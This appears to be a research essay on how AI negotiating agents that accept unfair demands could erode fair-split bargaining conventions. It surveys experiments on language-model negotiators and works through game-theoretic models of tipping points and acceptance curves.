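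On average, Opus sellers received $24.18 per deal from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, perhaps because Haiku and Opus buyers bought different things. The item-by-item estimates better measure how much the weaker model cost its users.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

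Some employees had asked for tough bargaining, but this made no significant difference. Their items were about as likely to sell as other people's and sold for roughly $6 more, but mostly because these employees had wanted higher prices to begin with. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less either. The experiment had so few people that it could have missed a modest effect.

It is tempting to conclude that Haiku is exploitable, but a worse price doesn't show that an agent will accept any demand. Consider a broken folding bicycle that sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. If the seller's lowest acceptable price was $30 and the buyer's highest was $100, Opus got an equal split and Haiku conceded 89% of the gain. But if the limits were $10 and $70, Haiku's deal was close to equal and it was Opus that took 92%. (Both pairs of limits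 are invented.)

Agents can also lose money before anyone makes an unfair demand. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and settled for $35. Haiku may simply have asked for too little, and might still have refused a buyer who demanded the ruby for $10. Testing this would require giving both models the same offers and seeing which ones they refuse.

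### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of player under identical conditions. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or decline.

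The researchers paid 216 people according to how much they gained. They then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal. The table shows averages for the version with three colours.

| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's gain, accepted trades | Proposer's gain, refused trades | Chips given per chip received, accepted trades |
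|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar total gains in different ways. People proposed trading roughly one chip for one chip, and their failed proposals would have earned the proposer more than their successful ones. This is consistent with people accepting offers less often as the proposer demands more. But people didn't know what the chips were worth to each other, so they could judge fairness only by counting chips. The averages also don't show how often people accepted each ratio.

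GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it asked for, and Qian and colleagues warn that greedier opponents could exploit this generosity. The warning is reasonable, but GPT-4o's generous proposals don't show whether it would accept a stingy one from someone else. Each group contained only people or only one kind of AI agent, so GPT-4o never faced the Bayesian agents' demands.

The Bayesian agents are programmed to accept any trade that leaves them better off, so their acceptance curve stays at 1 until a demand takes the whole gain. They refuse many proposals, but only when the proposer has misjudged their values and offered them a loss. No profitable trade fails because someone finds it unfair, which helps explain why these groups did best. A benchmark that scored agents on total gains would therefore rank the most exploitable ones first.

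### Tests with thousands of negotiations

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product would be. With the weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest.

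A side that agrees to a loss has in effect accepted a demand for more than the whole pie. The strongest models avoided losses, but an agent that does so could still accept a demand for 0.99 of the pie.

When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen figure could mean that Qwen buyers ask for a lot or that Qwen sellers concede a lot. Matches between different companies' strongest models suggest that the sellers concede a lot, since Qwen kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the others. An agent may be easier to exploit in one role than in the other, so a tester should measure a separate curve for each role.

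Of these negotiations, 98.9% ended in agreement, after about three rounds on average, so refusals mostly delayed deals rather than preventing them. Liang and Xu estimate that delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on the assumed penalty for waiting. Still, an over-demander who can wait has less to fear from an agent that refuses twice and then accepts.

An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the level of patience written into the prompt had by far the largest effect on how agents divided the gain. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, then had the agents play about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm, friendly instructions closed more deals but got less from the deals they closed, while those with dominant instructions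 got more.

This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where tough instructions made no clear difference. But the competition had far more data, and its entrants could test and refine their prompts. Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes. I would give the competition more weight on whether prompts *can* change how much an agent concedes. Project Deal may better show what happens when ordinary users ask their agent to be tough.

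Stronger models generally do better in these tests. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. Results also depend on the opponent. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model made aggressive opening offers that pushed weaker models into deals outside their own price limits. An agent that refuses a bad opening price might accept the same price after an even worse offer, so tests should include opponents that open with extreme demands.

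### Agents that don't shop around

An agent can also overpay because it doesn't look for alternatives. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and received proposals from the businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Some agents never waited to compare proposals.

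This bias weakens a protection that the one-offer tests leave out, the option to buy elsewhere. A customer who can get a better price from another seller has no need to refuse an offer on grounds of fairness, but the better price is useless if the agent never looks at it. The result doesn't show how high a price these agents would accept, because an agent that takes the first reasonable proposal may still turn down an outrageous one. A tester could find out by raising the price in the first proposal step by step while keeping the later proposals the same.

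Pressure can have a similar effect. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those in Project Deal, had to divide camping supplies with another group. Claude proposed a split worth a combined 39 points, but when the other side threatened to walk away, Claude agreed to that side's preferred split, worth 37. The other side would have accepted the 39-point split if Claude had repeated it. Because the score counted both groups' points, giving in was less foolish than it would be for an agent working for one side. This single case doesn't show how often the model yields to such threats.

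### The newest models

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Two copies of the same model bargained over the price of one item. In some negotiations the copies knew only that a profitable deal existed, and in others they knew both sides' exact limits.

Each outcome's score was four times the product of the two sides' shares. An equal split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and no deal scores 0. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

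A score of 0.17 could mean that the agents always agree on a split of about 96–4, with one side giving away almost everything. It could also mean that they split equally in 17% of negotiations and reach no deal in the rest because neither side gives way. Erdogan and colleagues found that Grok's agreements became less balanced with full information, even though its agents had made fairer offers during the negotiations. This points at least partly to the first explanation.

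They also ran a version with one offer and one reply, which is an ultimatum game when both sides know the limits. Sorting the replies in their released data by size of demand would give a first look at acceptance curves for recent models. The curves would be rough, because the design has only 30 such negotiations per model and each model chose its own offers. A fixed schedule of offers like Bin Tareaf's would test the demands that a model never makes to its own copies.

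### Which curves are known

| Who is responding | What researchers have measured | Is the acceptance curve known? |
|---|---|---|
| People, to offers from people | Acceptance by size of offer in ultimatum games | Yes, but it varies between societies |
| People, to offers from AI agents | How appropriate refusal seems | Not from judgements of appropriateness |
| Small language models | Acceptance of nine fixed offers | Roughly, for one-off offers |
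| Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Prices of real goods | No |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trades among copies of the same model | No |
| Agents negotiating supply contracts | Shares of the gain and loss-making deals | Only that weak models sometimes accept a loss |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | How evenly two copies divide a gain | Not yet, but existing data could give a rough one |

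## How many exploitable agents it takes when everyone else refuses

Because so few acceptance curves are known, we start with the case most favourable to fairness, in which every ordinary agent begins as a fair refuser. A share *e* of the population is exploitable and takes whatever the other side leaves. Agents meet at random, bargain once and don't know their partner's type.

The exploitable agents also keep giving in no matter how low their payoff is, like the AI agents in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), which keep a fixed strategy while the people around them learn.

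### One over-demander among fair refusers

A lone over-demander gets *d* from each exploitable partner and nothing from anyone else, for an average of *de*. Someone who asks for half gets 1/2 from everyone. Over-demanding therefore does better only if *de* > 1/2, or *e* > 1/(2*d*).

| Demand, *d* | Buyer's offer for the bicycle | Exploitable share needed, 1/(2*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $145 | 91% |
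| 0.6 | $140 | 83% |
| 0.7 | $130 | 71% |
| 0.9 | $110 | 56% |
| 1 | $100 | 50% |

If everyone else refuses unfair offers, a minority of exploitable agents can't make it profitable to demand more than a fair share, even for someone who demands the entire surplus. If 30% of sellers use agents that accept any offer above their limit, a buyer who always offers $110 for a bicycle succeeds three times in ten and gains $90 from each purchase. That averages $27 per attempt, compared with $50 for a buyer who offers $150.

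Small over-demands need more exploitable agents than large ones. In Young's model, small over-demands need fewer, because sellers would rather concede $5 than lose a sale. Fair refusers don't weigh the size of the concession against the loss of the deal, so asking for 0.55 loses as many deals as asking for 0.9 and earns less from the exploitable agents who accept.

Real agents will have different limits, so we have to check the condition for each demand. Suppose 40% of agents accept demands up to 0.9 and another 30% accept demands only up to 0.7. Asking for 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and asking for 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Asking for half earns 0.5, which is still slightly better, even though 70% of the population is exploitable.

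### How a minority moves the tipping point

Over-demanders become harder to displace as their numbers grow. If they make up a share *x* of the population, someone who asks for half gets nothing from them and earns (1 − *x*)/2 on average. Over-demanders still earn *de*, since only exploitable agents accept their demands. Over-demanding is the better choice once *x* exceeds 1 − 2*de*.

This calculation assumes a single population in which any two agents can meet. It also applies to a market with separate buyers and sellers if both sides have the same share of exploitable agents and the same share of over-demanders.

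| Exploitable share, *e* | Tipping point for *d* = 0.6 | Tipping point for *d* = 0.9 | Fair refusers left at that point (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | – |
| 10% | 88% | 82% | 8% |
| 20% | 76% | 64% | 16% |
| 30% | 64% | 46% | 24% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

With no exploitable agents, over-demanders earn nothing however many there are, so there is no tipping point. If 10% of the population is exploitable, there is one, but nine tenths of the ordinary agents would have to start asking for 0.9 to reach it. At 30%, about two thirds would have to.

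Suppose a population of 1,000 has 300 exploitable agents, 400 who ask for 0.9, and 300 who ask for half and refuse less. Those who ask for 0.9 earn 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average, while those who ask for half earn 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Agents who copy whoever earns more will go back to asking for half, and the convention recovers.

If 500 ask for 0.9 and only 200 ask for half, the over-demanders still earn 0.27, but the fair refusers earn 0.25. Some fair refusers switch, which lowers the earnings of those who remain, and this continues until nobody asks for half. The two groups earn the same when there are 460 over-demanders.

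The ordinary agents are in effect playing a stag hunt, a game in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Asking for half yields a high payoff if enough others do it. Asking for 0.9 yields 0.27 from the exploitable agents, whatever the other ordinary agents do. Each additional exploitable agent raises this guaranteed payoff.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied how agents who never change strategy affect play in several games, including this one. These "zealots" always cooperate, while ordinary agents copy others and are more likely to copy those who earn more. In their stag hunt simulations, ordinary agents switched abruptly from almost no cooperation to full cooperation when zealots made up about 15% of the population.

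Zealots had the opposite effect in the Hawk–Dove game, where it is best to yield to an aggressive opponent and to be aggressive toward a yielding one. Ordinary agents exploited the zealots, and cooperation among ordinary agents fell as the number of zealots rose. Exploitable bargainers reward greed, as in Hawk–Dove, but the population can tip, as in a stag hunt.

Cardillo and Masuda also found that the critical level of zealots depends heavily on the copying rule. In their analysis of very large populations playing the stag hunt, it was about 0.4 when payoffs influenced copying fairly strongly and about 0.08 when they influenced it weakly, because agents then often copied zealots regardless of payoff. The 46% figure above assumes that ordinary agents follow payoffs and don't copy the exploitable agents, so the threshold could differ in a market where people imitate with less regard for payoffs.

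Payoffs alone can't bring a fair population to its tipping point, because until then over-demanding earns less than asking for half. Something else has to push the population there, such as a popular buying agent instructed to demand 0.9 and never concede. A website that lists only completed sales could also do it, by making a demand of 0.9 look almost twice as profitable as asking for half.

Independent mistakes are dangerous mainly in small groups. In a group of ten with three exploitable members, four over-demanders are enough to tip the rest. If each of the seven ordinary members asked for 0.9 by mistake 10% of the time, four or more would do so at once about once in 370 rounds. In a group of 1,000 with the same share of exploitable members, the same error rate would produce about 70 over-demanders in a typical round, far fewer than the 460 needed to tip the rest.

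### After the population has tipped

Once nobody asks for half, the example has 700 over-demanders and 300 exploitable agents. Two over-demanders can't agree, so in 49% of meetings neither agent gets anything. The over-demanders earn 0.27 each on average, just over half what they earned under the fair convention.

No over-demander can do better by being the only one to return to asking for half. An agent who does so gets half only from the exploitable agents, for an average of 0.15. Over-demanding yields more however few exploitable agents there are, because the same agents who would give a fair demander 1/2 would give an over-demander *d*, which is more than 1/2. So the greedy state can last with 5% of agents exploitable, although 5% is too few to start it.

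Reducing the number of exploitable agents still makes the greedy state easier to leave. Asking for half has the highest payoff once fair refusers make up more than *e*(2*d* − 1) of the population. For a demand of 0.9, that is 24% when *e* is 0.3 but only 4% when *e* is 0.05. In the second case, a trade association might move its members out of the greedy state by persuading a few dozen in every thousand to insist on half.

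Suppose instead that the exploitable agents all leave the market. Over-demanders now earn nothing, while two fair refusers who meet get 1/2 each. If some people still ask for half, they earn more than the over-demanders and their numbers grow. If nobody does, the first person to ask for half also earns nothing, so recovery can't begin until at least two people do so at about the same time.

Recovery is less certain if ordinary people are willing to give way, as they are in Skyrms's model. In a market where everyone asks for 0.9, nobody earns anything, so a person who asks for 0.1 does better by getting 0.1 from each partner. Such people multiply until they make up one ninth of the population, at which point everyone earns 0.1. Someone who asks for half would then earn only 0.056. Exploitable people have taken the place of the exploitable AI agents, and the unfair outcome is stable without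 fixed agents.

A large enough group of fair refusers prevents this. If they make up more than 20% of the population when the exploitable agents leave, demanding half earns more than the 0.1 earned by yielding, and the fair convention returns. It may therefore be better to change exploitable agents' instructions than to remove the agents. If the 300 agents in the example began insisting on half, demanding half would immediately earn 0.15, yielding would earn 0.1 and over-demanding would earn nothing.

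### Ellingsen's model of obstinate and responsive agents

So far, the number of exploitable agents has been an assumption. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1997) lets evolution determine it, in a model where agents may recognise each other's strategies. Some agents are obstinate and make the same demand of everyone. Others, which Ellingsen calls sophisticated and later writers call responsive, work out what their opponent will demand and take the rest.

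Responsive agents are exploitable, but they also profit from modest opponents, taking 0.7 from someone who asks for 0.3. Two responsive agents split the pie equally when they meet. Khan (2018) points out in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* that this is an assumption, since the model has them respond only to obstinate opponents.

Recognition helps the responsive agents but not the over-demanders. An obstinate agent has to make the same demand of everyone, so it can't ask fair refusers for half and responsive agents for 0.9. The payoffs for over-demanding are therefore the same as with random, anonymous partners.

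*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) reports Ellingsen's result that no mix of strategies in this model is evolutionarily stable, but a range of mixes is neutrally stable. In each of these, more than half of the agents are obstinate and ask for exactly half, the rest are responsive, and every meeting ends in an equal split.

Fair refusers need a majority to make demands for more than half unprofitable. In a population of fair refusers and responsive agents, everyone earns 1/2. A newcomer who demands a share *d* greater than 1/2 gets *d* from the responsive agents and nothing from the fair refusers, for an average of *de*, where *e* is the share of responsive agents. If *e* is below 1/2, the newcomer earns less than 1/2 even if it demands everything. A newcomer who asks for less than half gets only what it asked for, so no newcomer can do better than the agents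 already there. Ellingsen's majority condition is the 1/(2*d*) threshold for a demand of 1.

The mixes are only neutrally stable, because a responsive newcomer also gets half from everyone it meets. The share of responsive agents can therefore drift, and Dawid and Dermietzel found that the equal split repeatedly broke down in simulations with persistent random changes of strategy.

Responsive agents are also the reason the unfair mixes from the ordinary demand game don't survive in this model. Suppose one ninth of the population asks for 0.1 and everyone else asks for 0.9, so everyone averages 0.1. A responsive newcomer gets 0.1 from the greedy agents and 0.9 from the modest ones, which averages 0.19. Responsive agents therefore spread and displace the modest ones.

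But responsive agents then attract larger demands. If 20% of agents are responsive and the other 80% ask for 0.9, both types earn 0.18. Someone who asks for 0.95 in that population earns 0.19, so demands rise again. The responsive agents earn less and less, and eventually nearly everyone asks for almost everything and gets nothing. Only the equal split avoids this, provided that most agents refuse to take less than half.

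A population won't necessarily settle into one of the neutrally stable mixes. Carpenter (2002), in *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, simulated several versions of the bargaining problem, including Ellingsen's. Dawid and Dermietzel report that the simulated population settled into one of these mixes only if it contained a certain minimum share of fair obstinate players.

Khan reaches a related result in a model where agents can't recognise each other. Each agent looks at a sample of past demands and responds by some rule. The only requirement is that if everyone in the sample asked for the same share, the agent asks for either that share or the rest of the pie. The only neutrally stable state is then the one in which everyone asks for half. An AI agent that takes whatever is left could satisfy this requirement, but one that always asks for 0.3 doesn't, because it would still ask for 0.3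 after seeing a sample in which everyone asked for half. Khan's result therefore doesn't cover markets that contain such agents.

### When the size of the pie is uncertain

Ellingsen's conclusion changes if the size of the pie varies enough. Obstinate agents then risk asking for more than is available, while flexible agents can adjust. Ellingsen found that when the environment is noisy enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail. Ellingsen (1995), a working paper also titled *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, calls this a trade-off between commitment and flexibility and says that "flexibility attracts greediness".

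An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The pie is either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. Obstinate agents have to choose their demand without knowing the size, but responsive agents can adapt to it. The first two columns of numbers each show a strategy's average earnings against one type of opponent. The last shows its average when 40% of the population is responsive and 60% demands 0.8.

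| Strategy | Against a responsive agent | Against an agent who asks for 0.8 | In the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Always asks for 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always asks for 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always asks for 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Two agents who both ask for 0.5 fail to agree whenever the pie is small, so they average 0.25 with each other. A responsive agent averages 0.5 against either of them. Asking for 0.4 is safer, but a responsive newcomer averages 0.6 in a population that does so. Responsive agents therefore spread, and agents who ask for 0.8 spread after them.

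If the size of the pie were known, demands could keep rising until responsive agents got almost nothing. Here, anyone who asks them for more than 0.8 loses the deal whenever the pie is small. This keeps the greedy demand at 0.8 and leaves responsive agents with 0.4 whenever the pie is large, which is enough for them to survive. The mix of greedy and responsive agents is stable, but 36% of meetings fail because both sides ask for 0.8.

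Uncertainty doesn't always favour responsive agents. According to Khan's summary, Ellingsen's model implies that only fair agents remain when the size of the pie varies somewhat. The abstract's condition that the environment be *sufficiently* noisy suggests that the amount of noise matters. The example also depends on responsive agents knowing the size of the pie when obstinate agents don't. A seller's AI agent that knows its own limit but not the buyer's lacks this advantage.

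### What the threshold depends on

In practice, the weakest assumption may be that people bargain only once. A buyer whose $110 offer is refused can usually offer $150 next. Suppose this second offer always succeeds, but the delay and the risk of losing the bicycle to someone else reduce the deal's value to the buyer by 10%. The buyer then gets 0.45 from a fair refuser instead of nothing. Opening with a demand of 0.9 is then better than opening with a fair offer if *e* exceeds 11%, compared with 56% when the buyer can make only one offer.

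The sellers in this example never accept less than half, but a buyer loses little by asking for more first. If the second offer were worth only half as much as an immediate fair deal, the threshold would be 38%. A site could therefore do a lot to protect its $150 convention by barring a buyer whose first offer fails from bidding on the same bicycle again that day.

The threshold also assumes that over-demanders can't choose whom they meet. An over-demander who could reliably find exploitable agents would profit however rare they were. And it assumes that ordinary agents refuse every unfair demand, whereas people in ultimatum games accept many of them. Any chance that ordinary agents will accept raises an over-demander's earnings and lowers the share of exploitable agents needed.

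Fair refusers may not keep refusing, because they earn less by doing so. In the population of 1,000 with 400 over-demanders, exploitable agents earn 0.34 on average, compared with 0.30 for fair refusers and 0.27 for over-demanders. Exploitable agents and fair refusers both get half from everyone else, but exploitable agents also get 0.1 from each over-demander. Someone choosing an AI agent by its results would therefore choose an exploitable one, even though over-demanders would earn nothing without these agents.

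Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that tough bargaining survives in a two-stage version of the demand game, where it can waste almost the entire surplus. But in the ultimatum game, selection eliminates it unless proposers can see beforehand that the responder has committed to rejecting low offers. A seller can make such a commitment visible by stating a firm price in the listing.

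Finally, the tipping point requires exploitable agents on both sides of the market. Suppose only sellers use them. No buyer then gives way, so a seller who over-demands earns nothing, and sellers keep asking for half. A buyer who asks for half therefore gets it from every seller. Asking for 0.9 earns a buyer more only if over 56% of sellers are exploitable, no matter how many other buyers are doing it. But if the sellers who refuse learn from recent demands, as in Young's model, enough greedy buyers could still persuade them to yield.

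## How steeply acceptance must fall as demands rise

Refusing every unfair offer protects an equal split, but it also ruins deals between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose a buyer thinks $145 is a fair price for a bicycle because its brakes are worn, while the seller thinks $150 is fair. If neither will accept a worse price than the one they think is fair, they lose $100 of gain from the trade over a $5 difference.

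AI agents could have many such disagreements. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* considers companies that train and deploy systems to negotiate for them without coordinating with each other. Two of these systems may have learned different ideas of fairness, so their negotiations can fail even if neither is greedy.

An agent can safely accept some unfair demands if the agents who make them earn no more, on average, than they would by asking for half. Exploitable agents make this harder to achieve because they raise the average payoff from unfair demands.

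### Giving some ground without rewarding it

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes Yudkowsky's descending series of bargains, each worse for both sides than the last. In its example, which starts with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), the agent loses two points at each step and the other side loses one, so neither gains by holding out for a later step. The other side prepares a similar list from its own idea of fairness, and they settle where the lists meet.

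Suppose a seller thinks both sides should get 0.5 of the gain and a buyer thinks the buyer should get 0.55. If both use steps in the same proportion as Yudkowsky's, their lists meet where the buyer gets 0.45 and the seller gets 0.40, and they waste the remaining 15%.

This is hard to do when two people are only haggling over a price, because lowering the price just moves money from the seller to the buyer. Yudkowsky later described a rule in which the agent instead accepts a demand of *d* with probability slightly below 1/(2*d*). Someone who demands *d* then gets slightly less than *d* × 1/(2*d*) = 1/2 on average, so they would have done better to ask for half.

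Under this rule, a seller accepts an offer of $130 about 71% of the time and an offer of $110 about 55% of the time. The seller makes an average of about $21 from each $130 offer, whereas a seller who refuses all unfair offers would make nothing. The buyer has no reason to prefer either offer to $150.

If a buyer can't tell sellers apart, the odds are the same whether each seller accepts $130 with 71% probability or 71% of sellers always accept it and the rest never do.

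### How exploitable agents change the curve

Whether over-demanding is worthwhile depends on how often people accept, regardless of who accepts. A demand of 0.9 is not worthwhile as long as fewer than 55.6% of all agents accept it. If 10% of agents are exploitable and always accept, they account for 10 of those percentage points. The other 90% must account for less than the remaining 45.6 points, so they must accept less than 50.6% of the time.

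For any demand, an over-demander earns *d* × [*e* + (1 − *e*) × *p*(*d*)] on average. This is less than 1/2 only if

*p*(*d*) < (1/(2*d*) − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The table gives the highest acceptance probability that ordinary agents can allow before over-demanding breaks even.

| Demand, *d* | Buyer's offer | No exploitable agents | 10% exploitable | 20% exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $145 | 0.909 | 0.899 | 0.886 |
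| 0.6 | $140 | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| 0.7 | $130 | 0.714 | 0.683 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | $110 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.444 |

The limit on acceptance reaches zero at *e* = 1/(2*d*), the threshold beyond which over-demanding is advantageous even if all ordinary agents refuse it. Below that threshold, ordinary agents have to refuse 1/(1 − *e*) times as often as they would without exploitable agents. If 20% of agents are exploitable, the rest have to refuse 25% more often at every level of over-demanding.

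Here *e* is the share of agents who accept a particular demand, so it can vary along the curve. If 20% of agents accept $140 but only 5% accept $110, the 20% column applies to the first offer, and ordinary sellers can accept the second up to 53% of the time.

Sellers must sometimes refuse even small over-demands. If everyone accepts a demand for exactly half, the acceptance curve has to fall from there with a slope of at least 2/(1 − *e*). Without exploitable agents, each extra 1% of the gain that a buyer asks for must reduce the chance of acceptance by about 2 percentage points. If 20% of agents are exploitable, it must reduce it by about 2.5 points, so a seller would refuse $149 about one time in 40. If sellers always accepted $149, no buyer would have a reason to offer $150.

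The comment on Yudkowsky's post that described the puzzle of a few exploitable agents also said that the slope down from the fair point must be steep enough to keep those agents from giving everyone else a reason to claim more. This condition specifies how steep the slope must be, which the comment did not.

For every dollar a buyer demands beyond half, ordinary sellers must reduce the buyer's average gain by more than *e*/(1 − *e*) dollars, where *e* is the fraction of sellers who are exploitable. This minimum is about 1 cent if 1% of sellers are exploitable, 11 cents if 10% are, and 25 cents if 20% are.

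### Why "slightly less" may not be enough

If agents accept with probability exactly 1/(2*d*), over-demanders and fair demanders earn the same, so a single exploitable agent makes over-demanding more profitable. Accepting slightly less often provides a safety margin. If ordinary agents accept with probability (1 − *m*)/(2*d*), where *m* is the margin, over-demanding earns more than fair demanding once the exploitable share *e* exceeds *m*/(2*d* − 1 + *m*). The table shows this threshold.

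| Demand, *d* | 2% margin | 5% margin | 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

A 2% margin, a plausible reading of "slightly less", fails at a demand of 0.9 once 2.4% of agents are exploitable. An over-demander gains more from each exploitable agent when the demand is larger, so it makes sense for the margin to grow with the demand. If 10% of the population is exploitable, ordinary agents need a margin of 2.2% at a demand of 0.6 and 8.9% at a demand of 0.9.

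The extra profit from over-demanding can be tiny. Suppose 3% of sellers are exploitable and the rest use a 2% margin. A buyer who always offers $110 makes an average of $50.23, compared with $50 for a buyer who offers $150. Many people wouldn't notice the difference, but an AI agent trained on the results of millions of purchases might.

If all buyers switched to $110, 44% of negotiations would fail. Buyers would still average $50.23, which is 23 cents more than before, but the average seller's gain would fall from $50 to less than $6. The total gain would fall by nearly half.

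This example has no tipping point because a buyer's earnings depend only on how sellers respond. The first buyer to offer $110 gains as much as the last. With fair refusers on both sides of a market, however, over-demanding is unprofitable until many others are already doing it.

Sellers can also fix the problem easily if they know about it. Raising their margin from 2% to 2.5% would make $150 the better offer again. But they would need a good estimate of how many sellers accept $110.

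### What extra refusals cost

To the seller, the buyer who sincerely thinks $145 is fair seems to be demanding 0.55. Without exploitable agents, the seller has to refuse about 9% of such offers to keep them from being profitable. If 20% of agents are exploitable, that rises to about 11%. For a disagreement twice as large, the refusal rate rises from about 17% to 21%.

This seems a small loss to accept for protecting the convention. A seller who prepares for 20% exploitable agents when there are none loses about two extra deals in every hundred with buyers like this one, while preparing for none when 20% are exploitable makes every over-demand in the table above profitable. Refusing every over-demand would also deter over-demanding, but it would lose all of these deals.

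A seller can also refuse a fair offer by mistake. Suppose the seller thinks the buyer would pay up to $220, when the real limit is $200. The seller then believes there is $120 to share and considers $160 fair. An offer of $150 looks like a demand for 0.58 of that amount, so the seller refuses it 14% of the time, or 18% if the curve allows for 20% exploitable agents. Each refusal costs the buyer and the seller $50 each. If half of all sellers made this mistake, about 9% of fair offers would fail at the 18% refusal rate.

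Buyers can exploit the opposite mistake. If a buyer falsely convinces the seller that $180 is the most they can pay, an offer of $140 looks like an equal split and the seller always accepts. No acceptance curve protects against this, because the seller misjudges the size of the demand. Agents that try to enforce fairness therefore need evidence of what a deal is worth to the other side.

### Armstrong's alternative

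Stuart Armstrong proposed in a comment that each side receive what the other considers its fair share. If the seller thinks the buyer should get $50 and the buyer thinks the seller should get $45, they get those amounts and waste the remaining $5. The buyer gains nothing by claiming $55. The seller does better than under the probabilistic rule, which would give them about $41 on average.

Another participant argued that unexploitable agents would move towards this result anyway, because both would want to waste as little as possible and would keep reducing the penalties on their lists almost to nothing. In this view, Armstrong's rule is the limit of Yudkowsky's.

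A commenter in the thread objected that agents lose nothing by over-claiming under the rule, so spite alone can lead them to do it. The commenter called agents "pirates" if they harm others whenever they lose nothing by doing so. Even a tiny penalty stops a pirate, so the commenter preferred Yudkowsky's approach.

But a very small penalty isn't enough if a share *e* of agents is exploitable. An over-claimer gains a dollar from each of them for every extra dollar claimed, so ordinary agents have to impose a loss of more than *e*/(1 − *e*) dollars, as under the probabilistic rule. If 20% of agents are exploitable, for example, we could keep Armstrong's rule but take slightly more than 25 cents from each side for every dollar by which their claims add up to more than the gain. At exactly 25 cents, over-claiming would break even.

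The table compares these rules for the honest disagreement over $5.

| Rule | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Lists with Yudkowsky's steps | $45.00 | $40.00 | $15.00 |
| Probabilistic acceptance, no exploitable agents | $50.00 | $40.91 | $9.09 |
| Armstrong's rule, no penalty | $50.00 | $45.00 | $5.00 |
| Probabilistic acceptance, 20% exploitable | $48.75 | $39.89 | $11.36 |
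| Armstrong's rule with a 25-cent penalty | $48.75 | $43.75 | $7.50 |

The steps in Yudkowsky's example waste more than probabilistic acceptance does, and they are steeper than necessary here. An over-demander loses at least 50 cents for every dollar claimed beyond half, which is enough to deter over-demanding as long as less than a third of the population is exploitable.

A penalty wastes less than random refusal because the sale still goes through, but it is hard to dispose of the money without benefiting either side. One commenter suggested a third agent to collect whatever the other two couldn't agree on. In the bicycle market, the website could hold the disputed $5 and give it to a charity. The arrangement fails if either side can bribe the recipient to return its share, and a recipient with a stake in the deal can't be neutral.

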